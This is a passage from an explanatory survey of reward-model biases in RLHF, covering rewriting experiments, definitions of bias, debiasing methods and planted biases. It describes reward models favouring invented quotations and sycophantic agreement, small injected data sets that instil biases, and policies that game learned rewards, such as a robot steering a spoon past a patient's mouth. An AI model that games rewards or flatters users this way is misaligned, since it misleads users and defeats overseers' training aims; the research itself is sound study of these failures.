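RATE can test a feature only after someone has named it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use rewriting to search for unnamed biases. They examined Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time.

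To start the search, a language model reads several answers to a prompt, along with their rewards, and proposes features that might explain the higher rewards. A second language model edits each feature into other answers. The search keeps a feature if adding it raises the reward while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to prefer the answer without it. The judge's preference doesn't show whether people would agree. Another language model then proposes variations on the features that were kept, and the cycle repeats.

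For the final check, three language models from different companies make the edits: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each editor's pairs yield a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the feature had no effect. Wang and colleagues double the middle p-value, then multiply it by 17 because they are testing 17 candidate features. The result must be below 0.01, so at least two of the three editors must produce a low p-value. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

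The measured effect of some features depended heavily on which editor rewrote the responses. In brainstorming for TikTok videos, long bullets of several sentences raised the reward by 6.37 points with one editor but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two, and this feature failed the test. Encouraging a conspiracy theorist to gather evidence passed, with effects of 1.73, 2.08 and −0.17. Using only one editor could have reversed either result.

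Comparing three editors can't reveal an error they all make. If they all fix typos, they will agree on an estimate that includes the effect of fixing typos. RATE's second rewrite addresses this problem. Wang and colleagues usually compare the original answer with a single rewrite, because most originals lack the feature, and instead tell the editors to leave mistakes alone. A study that had several editors rewrite each answer twice would guard against both shared errors and those specific to one editor.

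### Spaces, lists and invented quotations

The strangest bias the search found was a higher reward for answers with three spaces between words. For questions about politics, the extra spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points with each of the three editors, while the judge chose the oddly spaced version 2 per cent of the time. A short script could insert the spaces and change nothing else, so this edit can isolate the feature about as well as any edit could.

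However, the effect of extra spaces varies by topic. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on all 20 topics. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed and lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The effect was clearly positive in eleven topics, clearly negative in seven and indistinguishable from zero in two. The simple average across topics is 0.07, so an audit that reported only this average would have missed these effects, even though the spacing moves the reward by more than a point in most topics.

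The effect of list formatting also depends on the prompts. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, putting an answer into list form changed the reward by 0.02 points, give or take 0.14. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30 points. Bold text raised the reward on both sets, by 0.39 and 1.04 points, and emojis lowered it on both.

The search also found that Skywork-V2-8B rewards invented evidence. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding a quotation from a named official raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and had the editors add invented details of any kind. This raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 16 per cent of the time.

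It is harder to say what the reward model responds to in these answers. One original declined to discuss a newspaper's corrections, and an editor appended a denial from an imaginary editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. This added a falsehood, but it also made a very short answer longer and more responsive to the question. For the broader test, Wang and colleagues told the editors to preserve the approximate length and whether the answer was a refusal. The standard instructions mention length but not refusals, and the editors could not always follow them. In another case, an editor added advice to see a mental health professional to the reply "I can't help with that", lengthening it from 5 words to 18. That kind of advice raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points on average. Appending an equally long sentence about something else would show how much of the increase came from the advice.

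### Planting a bias to see whether the search finds it

A search that finds some biases may still miss many more. To check, Wang and colleagues planted known biases. They chose three features that a simple text-matching rule can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. In one copy of a reward model, they raised the reward of every answer with the chosen feature by a fixed amount, and in another copy they lowered it by the same amount. They added random noise to the rewards in both copies to stand in for all the other influences on the score. They then checked whether the language model that proposes candidate biases would name the planted feature.

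The language model often found the planted feature, even when the noise was much larger than the planted signal. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not rely strictly on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It may partly be guessing features that reward models are likely to favour, which would work less well for something as odd as triple spacing. The language model did best when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share did not, and it can't pick up a feature that is absent from every answer. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain.

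This experiment tests the proposals but not the rewriting. Adding a bonus for the target feature would be a poor test of rewriting anyway. If lists get an extra 2 points, the estimated effect of lists will rise by 2 as long as the editor reliably adds lists, whatever else it changes. A better test would add the bonus to something the editor should leave alone, such as correct spelling. The estimate for lists should then stay the same, and any shift would measure how much the editor's other changes affect it.

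### Adding a feature and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting to test explanations of individual scores. A language model reads two answers and suggests why the reward model scored one higher, for example because that answer asks the user for clarification. An editor then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

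Most plausible explanations of why an answer scored well fail when tested by editing the answer. GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions 35 to 38 per cent of the time across three reward models. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on examples of passed and failed explanations reached 38 to 48 per cent. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence until someone has tried the edit.

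Requiring both directions also offers some protection against polishing. If the editor's polish adds p to every answer's reward, the first half of the test becomes easier and the second half harder, so an explanation can pass both only if the behaviour is worth more than p. However, the test records only whether the reward rose or fell, so a quarter of explanations would pass if edits moved the reward up or down at random. He and colleagues did try random edits, but they compared them with the targeted ones on rewriting quality, not reward, so the true rate of passes by chance is unknown.

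One of their examples shows how an edit can appear to confirm an explanation for the wrong reason. The proposed explanation was that the reward model favours answers that ask which kind of wave the user means. The lower-scoring answer ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. Replacing that question with one about types of wave raised the reward by 2.47 points, but it also removed a distraction. Removing the request for clarification from the higher-scoring answer, which involved no such swap, lowered the reward by only 0.31 points.

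### Features that bring content with them

Some features are hard to isolate, even with careful editing. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) explain why in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They divide a text into the feature of interest and everything else. A feature's natural effect includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, so the natural effect of humour in film scripts would include some of the effect of optimism. Its isolated effect is the difference in outcomes between texts with and without the feature when the rest of the text follows the same distribution in both groups.

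For an isolated effect to exist, the rest of the text must leave the feature free to vary. Lin and colleagues call this condition overlap, and state it as

0 < P(feature present | rest of the text) < 1.

Length can meet the condition if "the rest" means the facts stated, because the same facts can take 50 words or 100, but not if it means all the words, since the words determine the length. The more of B that B-long has to preserve, the fewer ways an editor has to lengthen B. A researcher who matches existing answers faces the same trade-off.

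Even when the facts stay the same, lengthening a response adds other features, such as repetition or digression, that have their own effects. Hu and colleagues found that their judge marked down both answers padded with broad, unrelated details and the same answer pasted three times. Fein and colleagues had a language model make correct answers to school mathematics problems more verbose, to an average of 477 words, and required only that the answers stay correct. One reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, scored the verbose versions higher, while some state-of-the-art ones scored them lower. Because the amount of explanation could change too, these results concern verbosity in correct solutions and don't isolate word count.

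"The effect of length" needs a more specific name, such as the effect of restating the same facts in twice as many words. He et al. give a good example, in which they follow "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a second sentence that says the same thing. Their example for expressions of uncertainty is less successful because it adds that one can be 80 to 90 per cent confident in the estimate, which is a new and possibly false claim. Edits to hedging, confidence and agreement with the user all have this problem, because they usually change what the answer asserts. Edits to bold text and spacing mostly avoid it.

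### The network as a black box

All these methods use only the reward model's input text and output score, so they work on any reward model, including one whose internals are secret. For the same reason, even a clean result can't be used to locate where in the network the effect arises.

Suppose triple spaces do raise the score of an answer about politics by 1.2 points and lower the score of an email. One direction in the network might represent whether the spacing suits the topic, or separate parts of the network might respond to the spacing and the topic, with their effects combined only later. Comparing the rewritten pairs can't distinguish between these explanations.

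## When is an effect on the reward a bias and not a sound preference?

A rewriting experiment can measure how a change to an answer affects its reward, but we also need a standard for what the reward should have done to decide whether the effect is a bias. For example, correcting a wrong date should raise the reward, so that effect is a sound preference. Putting triple spaces between words shouldn't raise the reward, but for some questions it does, and that effect is a bias.

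In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly likewise defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. This definition covers both a coin that usually lands heads, which is biased relative to a fair coin, and a referee who isn't impartial, though only the referee's bias carries blame.

Researchers use three main standards to decide whether a reward model's preference is a bias, and these can give different results for the same pair of answers. Suppose a reward model scores B-long 0.5 above B, the short answer about autumn leaves, and both state the same true facts. If the standard is that length should not matter once correctness is fixed, the whole 0.5 is bias. If the standard is human preference, the 0.5 is correct if 62 per cent of readers choose B-long, because that is the share a gap of 0.5 predicts. If the standard is a developer's written rule that answers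 should be brief unless the user asks for detail, the 0.5 is a bias however many readers prefer B-long.

### Correctness held fixed

When researchers hold correctness constant, as Fein and colleagues did for school mathematics, a program can often check the answers, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with automatic checks, built from benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the checks marked each answer right or wrong. One baseline, called NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently scores answers by length alone. It picked the correct answer over an incorrect one 46 per cent of the time, and only 31 per cent of the time for coding, so favouring length doesn't help a reward model on these tasks.

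The standard helps little when both answers are correct or when no answer key exists. One correct proof can be much clearer than another, and the standard, read strictly, would count preferring the clearer one as bias. Frick and colleagues also found that correctness and human preference can differ. They trained nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models in Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy at predicting earlier human votes predicted the new votes better than its accuracy on correctness did. However, both sets of votes came from visitors to the same site, so any taste in style they share would help the prediction. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the new votes for style, their correlation with accuracy on earlier votes fell slightly, and their correlation with accuracy on correctness did not change.

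Whether a preference for agreeing with the user is a bias depends on whether the user's claim is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement that the claim does not warrant. The study used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets validated what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. This margin does not by itself show a preference for flattery, because it was larger, at 14.5 points, for valid factual claims, where agreement is the right response. A reward model that learned to favour agreement from those cases would not be biased by this standard, unless it also favoured agreement with false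 claims.

### What people prefer

Human preference can be used as a standard for essays and advice, which correctness doesn't cover, and most reward models are trained to predict it. It also makes imperfect rewriting less of a problem. If people and a reward model compare the same two texts, any unintended polishing by the rewriter can affect both judgments, so a disagreement between them is real even if we have misnamed the feature that caused it.

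People have biases too. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), human annotators preferred the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and the answer with a list 69 per cent of the time, though some of those answers may have been better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators favour assertive answers and give factual errors too little weight in their overall scores. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), people tended to prefer truthful responses to sycophantic ones, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a particular form of labeller bias predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

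Asking more annotators does not correct an error they share. If each has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the better answer, the majority in a panel of three will recognise it 35 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will do worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push annotators in the same direction, so checks on their agreement will not reveal the problem.

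Some annotators may have no stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Measured preferences also depend on which annotators researchers choose and how they put the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the margin was 2.3 points against agreement.

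A reward model that perfectly matches human biases on ordinary answers may still fail later. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length because people showed a similar bias in the data they had examined. After the benchmark became a leaderboard, AI systems proved able to exploit the automatic judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

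### A written specification

A developer can instead write down how answers should look. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, included default guidance on formatting, from bullet points to code snippets. Such a rule can settle whether a how-to guide should be a list, which an answer key cannot do. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it, and it need not reflect the habits of the data labellers.

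Researchers usually have a language model apply the rule to thousands of responses. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. *SpecEval* (2025) found that judges differ in strictness and that two of them slightly favoured their own outputs. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) observes that the specification has no ground truth, so there is no answer key to settle such disagreements.

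Turning a value into grading criteria can also change it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small language model on rewards from a judge that used these rubrics. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rubrics favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers chose the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 chosen at random gave effects in both directions.

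### Five features, judged by people and by reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) make the most direct use of the human standard. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs of responses, amplifying the feature in one response of each pair. Most of the questions used to test vagueness came from researchers asking about language technology, while those used to test sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair by majority vote, and four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

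Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Write M = 1 if the reward model scores the amplified version higher and M = 0 if not, and H = 1 if the human majority prefers the amplified version and H = 0 if not. Then, averaging over pairs,

skew = average of M, and miscalibration = average of |M − H|.

Skew is how often the reward model picks the version with more of the feature, and the average of H gives the human skew. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the majority disagree. Both measures depend only on which version scores higher, so a reward lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3.

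On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The figure was above 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon and about 15 per cent for structure. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 per cent of the time. For jargon the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. For structure they were about equal, with the reward models scoring the structured version higher roughly nine times in ten. Judged against human preferences, the very strong effect of structure on the reward was therefore hardly a bias, while the much weaker effect of jargon was a serious one.

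Comparing skews alone would hide part of the problem with jargon. The reward models' skew exceeds the human skew by 26.6 points, but they disagree with people on more than 50 per cent of pairs. So on at least 12 per cent of pairs, people preferred the jargon and the reward models did not. Those pairs make up over half of all the pairs on which people preferred it. Picking the jargon at random 47.5 per cent of the time would produce disagreement with the majority on about 48 per cent of pairs, so the reward models did no better than chance at predicting when people would prefer it.

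The human verdicts are more reliable for some of the five features than for others. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues publish imply that, on pairs with a majority verdict, all three judges agreed this often: 57 per cent of the time for vagueness, 42 for structure, 32 for jargon, 22 for sycophancy and 16 for length. Three people tossing coins would agree 25 per cent of the time, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. For length, the overall preference for shorter versions is too strong to be luck, but the verdict on any one pair is close to worthless. For sycophancy, even an ideal reward model would show high miscalibration. The judges agreed most on vagueness, but for that feature they were the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing.

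Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4 per cent of the time, but when people chose between rewritten versions, they preferred the one with jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. Two likely reasons for the gap are that the questions differ and that jargon in natural answers often comes with expertise. Anyone who uses human preference as the standard still has to decide whether that means preference for a feature alone or for the feature together with the qualities that usually accompany it.

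The same study shows the risk of using language models in place of human judges. Three commercial models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about 50 per cent of the time. A developer who used the models' choices as the standard would wrongly conclude that the reward models should favour sycophancy more.

### Training against a preference that people share

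Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer over this new version. Each feature got between 500 and 1,000 such examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely moved. The average conceals a split:

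| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After retraining, miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The feature appears in the worse answer in every new example, so retraining teaches the reward model to penalise it whatever the question. That helps with jargon, which people usually dislike. But people preferred the structured version about nine times in ten, so when retraining switches the model's choice from the structured version to the plain one, the new choice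 will usually be the one people don't want. Miscalibration is at least as large as the gap between how often the model and people choose the version with the feature, and for structure, retraining widened that gap from almost zero to about 10 points.

For sycophancy, the reward models initially chose the agreeable version less often than people did, and reducing that rate further widened the gap. It is less clear than for structure that this made the models worse, because the judges agreed so little with each other. Someone who judged responses by whether the user's claim was valid might welcome a reward model that less often favors agreeing that modern art is lazy.

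The intervals show that the measured rises could be due to chance, since there are only about 100 pairs per feature. The skews are stronger evidence of overcorrection than the rises are.

The improvement for length was also limited. Retraining made the reward models favour longer versions less, but there is little sign that they got better at recognising when people preferred the longer one. It closed more than half the gap between the models' skew and people's, but removed only 3.4 points of disagreement. If every changed choice went from the longer version to the shorter, about 9 points of the change went towards the majority and 6 away from it.

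### Padding and completeness

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length pairs with a short sentence on the benefits of exercise and a longer version of it. The longer version is full of inflated phrases, but it also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. If a reward model prefers the longer version, the cause could be the inflated phrases or the facts.

In a causal graph, length can affect reward through two paths. One runs from length through completeness to reward, because longer responses have room for more facts and steps, which deserve credit. The other runs directly from length to reward and represents any increase that extra words bring regardless of content. The total effect of length combines the two. A correction should remove the direct effect and keep the effect through completeness.

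Kim and colleagues give a rule that follows this division. They treat content and length as separate causes of the response, and they diagnose length bias when the reward model prefers a longer answer whose content is the same or worse, but not when the preferred answer has better content.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points per relevant fact and 0.01 points per word, and that 100 extra words bring one extra fact on average. The total effect of 100 words is then 3 points, of which 1 is illegitimate. The table compares a correction that subtracts only the direct effect with one that subtracts the total:

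| Added to an answer | Original change in reward | After subtracting 0.01 per word | After subtracting 0.03 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words of padding | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| 100 words with one new fact | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| 200 words with one new fact | +4 | +2 | −2 |

The larger correction makes reward unrelated to length on average, but it gives no credit for a fact explained in 100 words and penalises one that takes 200. Dubois and colleagues remove the whole contribution of length from their leaderboard. Doing the same to a reward model is riskier, particularly if Hu and colleagues are right that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes its own correction but leaves open whether the correct correlation between length and preference is zero.

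*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measured how ignoring this affects a reward model's accuracy. On a dataset of human comparisons between long-form answers, an ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 62.2 per cent of the time. Two standard corrections, one that rebalances the training data and one that separates length from quality inside the model, lowered agreement to 59.1 and 57.9 per cent respectively. On the pairs that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive, the error rate rose from 19.5 per cent to about 44 and 45 per cent. They defined these pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by what the prompt called for, so a reward model that simply favours longer answers would do well on them. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections removed something useful.

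Their own method lets the prompt decide how much length should count:

reward = quality + p(prompt) × length score,

where the network learns all three parts. It reached 63.2 per cent accuracy, slightly above the uncorrected model, while the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.02. The formula also allows for prompts where length matters in its own right, as when a user asks for fifty words or for a long essay, and the direct arrow is then legitimate too.

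Agreement with the user needs a different causal graph, because its effect on the reward is legitimate only when the user's claim is true. Removing this effect everywhere would lower the reward for correctly telling users that they are right. A correction therefore has to depend on whether the claim is true, and the reward model needs some way to judge that.

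## Can changes to the training data show where a bias comes from?

A reward model learns from labelled pairs, so the labels are the first place to look for the source of a bias. Singhal and colleagues found that in open preference datasets the longer response is chosen 56 to 63 per cent of the time. A researcher has to change an imbalance like this and retrain the model to find out whether it causes length bias.

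The experiment needs two datasets that differ only in how often the feature goes with the chosen response. The researcher trains a reward model on each, from the same starting model and with the same settings, and then measures the feature's effect on the reward in both with counterfactual pairs. The contribution of the data is

ATE(model trained on the altered data) − ATE(model trained on the original data).

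### A few hundred pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran this experiment on bold text and lists. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the pattern. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a new reward model, built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, on each mixture. They tested each model on 200 other pairs that differed only in the pattern, counting ties as half a win.

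| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Wins for the bold version (%) | Wins for the list version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5 |

The smallest share is about 100 pairs, and 0.70 per cent is about 500. The added pairs are the only planned difference between the rows, so they must have produced most of the preference for bold text and lists.

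So few pairs are enough partly because the two responses in each added pair differ only in bold text. A network that ignores bold text scores them equally and has a loss of 0.69 on that pair, however well it judges content. It can reduce that loss only by letting bold text affect its scores. The responses in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, and training spreads the credit among them. The 0.70 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary pairs it takes to create a bias. It shows that the bold bias of a released reward model could have arisen this way, but not that it did.

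### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

Ordinary preference data often can't show which feature the judges cared about. Suppose every fact in the data takes 100 words to state, and the chosen answer has four facts in 400 words while the rejected one has two facts in 200. A reward of 1 point per fact, a reward of 0.01 points per word, and any weighted average of the two all put the chosen answer ahead by 2 points. The loss is 0.13 in every case, so it doesn't favour one reward over another. But if two answers state the same facts and one is 200 words longer, the per-fact reward scores them equally, while the per-word reward scores the longer one 2 points higher.

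Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) state the general problem in *RRM*. Let S be the difference in real quality between two responses and A the difference in some artefact, and let the probability of preferring the first response be σ(β_S·S + β_A·A). If A always equals k·S, the data determine only the sum β_S + k·β_A, so a model with β_A = 0 can fit exactly as well as one with a large β_A. If the correlation is weaker, enough data will separate the two coefficients, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment suggests that accuracy on ordinary pairs won't show when the data are insufficient.

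Robotics provides a cleaner demonstration because the true reward is a known formula. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used such formulas to label 52,326 pairs of simulated robot movements, trained a reward network on the labels, and then trained a policy on the network's rewards.

| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success of policy trained on learned reward (%) | Success of policy trained on true reward (%) |
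|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the one trained on the true reward, so the policies did not fail because of too little training. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the movements that got close to the mouth were also the ones that went far in that direction. The network learned to reward going far in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head.

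In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues could then remove the suspected cause, the inputs for the arm's joint angles and speeds. The true reward doesn't depend on them, and deleting them drastically improved the policy. The more of these inputs remained, the worse the policy did. Nobody can do the same with text, because length isn't a separate input. Corrections for language models have to change the training pairs or the training objective, and each relies on an assumption about which features should matter.

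### Responses paired with the wrong prompt

Liu and colleagues assume a causal graph in which two things influence the preference label. The first is a contextual signal (how much better one response serves the prompt), which depends on the prompt and both responses. The second is artefacts such as length and bold text, which depend on the responses alone. They want a reward model that ignores these artefacts.

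The researchers added responses written for other prompts to the training data. They labeled a response written for the prompt as better than any response written for a different one, and labeled two responses from other prompts as a tie. For example, a long answer and a short answer about vaccines might both be paired with a question about autumn leaves, and training then pushes the model to rate them equally. The researchers dropped additions that were too easy, and the rest increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

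Liu and colleagues built their models on Gemma 2 9B. The models read both responses together and output a preference, rather than scoring each response separately. With the extra training pairs, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, with a gain of 14 points on hard chat questions and a loss of 4 on reasoning. In a second test, they planted a known cause of bias by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10 per cent of the chosen responses. They trained models on this data with and without the extra pairs, then used them for best-of-N selection among responses that sometimes had the same opening. The model trained with the extra pairs selected responses with that opening less often.

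They also offer a proof that the added pairs stop artefacts from influencing the reward, but a reward can fit every added pair and still be biased. Suppose off-topic responses get 0 points and on-topic responses get 10 points plus 0.01 per word. On-topic responses always beat off-topic ones, and off-topic responses always tie, as the added pairs require, but longer on-topic responses still score higher. The planted-opening test suggests that training doesn't produce a reward like this in practice, or not entirely. That experimental finding covers only one artefact and doesn't guarantee anything about others.

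The graph also misclassifies some features. A reader could spot the nonexistent "autumn hormone" as an error without seeing the prompt, so under the graph it would count as an artefact. Agreement with the user depends on what the user said, so it counts as contextual signal, and the correction isn't designed to remove it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also uses wrong-prompt ties, but it starts from the features that should matter. In its causal graph, the true reward depends only on the question and a short list of causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance. It treats everything else about an answer as spurious, even if it correlates with those attributes, so the method doesn't need a list of spurious features. A language model names the causal attributes for each question, then rewrites answers to improve or degrade one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns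 to prefer the better version. These pairs are on topic, so they give evidence about content in the setting where the reward model will be used.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports gains on RewardBench of up to 5.3 per cent on average, 7.1 per cent for reasoning and 12.4 per cent for safety. Those figures are evidence of a better reward model, but they don't measure how much the effect of any particular surface feature fell. The rewrites also change surface features. In one of the paper's examples, a rewrite makes an answer about global warming more accurate by adding explanations, which presumably also makes it longer. A separate rewrite for conciseness has the opposite effect, but whether the two effects cancel out depends on which attributes the language model named.

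Kim and colleagues use the reward model's inconsistency to choose new training pairs. Suppose the model prefers answer A to a shorter answer B. An editor writes several versions of both answers with the same content but different lengths. If the preference flips in more than half of the comparisons, Kim and colleagues treat the original preference as length bias and train the model to prefer B to a version of A that matches B's length. In choosing this label, they assume that the reward model judges content correctly once lengths are equal, which may not hold for a model whose preferences were just shown to be inconsistent.

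### Making the reward independent of length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective rather than the training pairs. Its causal graph includes a named spurious factor Z, such as length, which influences part of the response and also directly affects the label, because human judges are biased. The goal is counterfactual invariance, which means the reward should stay the same if Z changes while everything that doesn't depend on Z is held fixed.

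Checking this directly would require counterfactual pairs, which they regard as too hard to obtain. They use a consequence of their graph instead, which is that an invariant reward must be statistically independent of Z. For length, they sort responses into bins and add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′).

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

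The test used 1,727 question-and-answer examples with a planted cue. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80 per cent of examples and the rejected response in the other 20 per cent. Policies trained on the resulting rewards were then compared by the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. That share was 92.7 per cent with the ordinary reward model, 62.6 per cent with the penalised one, and 19.8 per cent with a variant that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

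The variant probably did better because it compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, which avoids much of the conflict with the preference labels. Chosen responses should score higher, and most of them contain the phrase, so forcing equal rewards with and without the phrase across the whole dataset makes it harder to get the preferences right. It's less clear that either version reduced sycophancy, since the prompt template always had the user suggest the correct answer, which made "you are right" a true statement.

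With real length bias, the conflict is harder to avoid. A reward that only counts correct facts is invariant to length, but if the long answers in the dataset contain more facts, it isn't independent of length and the penalty would apply to it. Independence also doesn't guarantee invariance, since a confounder can offset a real effect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient, and it is necessary only if the legitimate part of a response doesn't vary with Z, as in their graph.

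A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, models classified film reviews as positive or negative after training on data that linked positive reviews to a concept such as music. The variant that had worked best against the planted phrase also reduced this bias most, but average accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the concept fell from 74 to 61 per cent. The simpler penalty removed less of the bias and raised accuracy to 88 per cent.

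*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves when features that vary with a bias can be separated from those that don't. The proof assumes that hidden variables generate each text. Some of these vary with a measured stand-in for the bias, such as length, and the rest are independent of it. If the first group varies enough with the stand-in, the second group can be recovered from the data, up to a reversible re-encoding. A reward model trained only on the second group then gives scores that are independent of length.

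It may contain no information about completeness either. The theorem defines the variables worth keeping as those independent of the stand-in, so completeness is discarded whenever longer answers tend to be more complete.

A second theorem replaces the stand-in with several judges, each of whom weighs some of the hidden variables. It shows that the variables all the judges weigh can be recovered. These are the legitimate variables only if every judge weighs every legitimate variable and no spurious variable influences all the judges. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious variable shared by every judge would look the same as a legitimate one.

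Their experiments cover only the case with a known stand-in. They used questions with the same planted phrase about being right, varied how often the phrase accompanied the better answer at test time, and recorded each method's worst accuracy. This was 63 per cent for their method, 54 for the independence penalty and 47 for an ordinary reward model, compared with 49 for random scores. The reward models were small networks on top of BERT, an older language model, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact accuracies.

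### Reweighting 74,508 pairs

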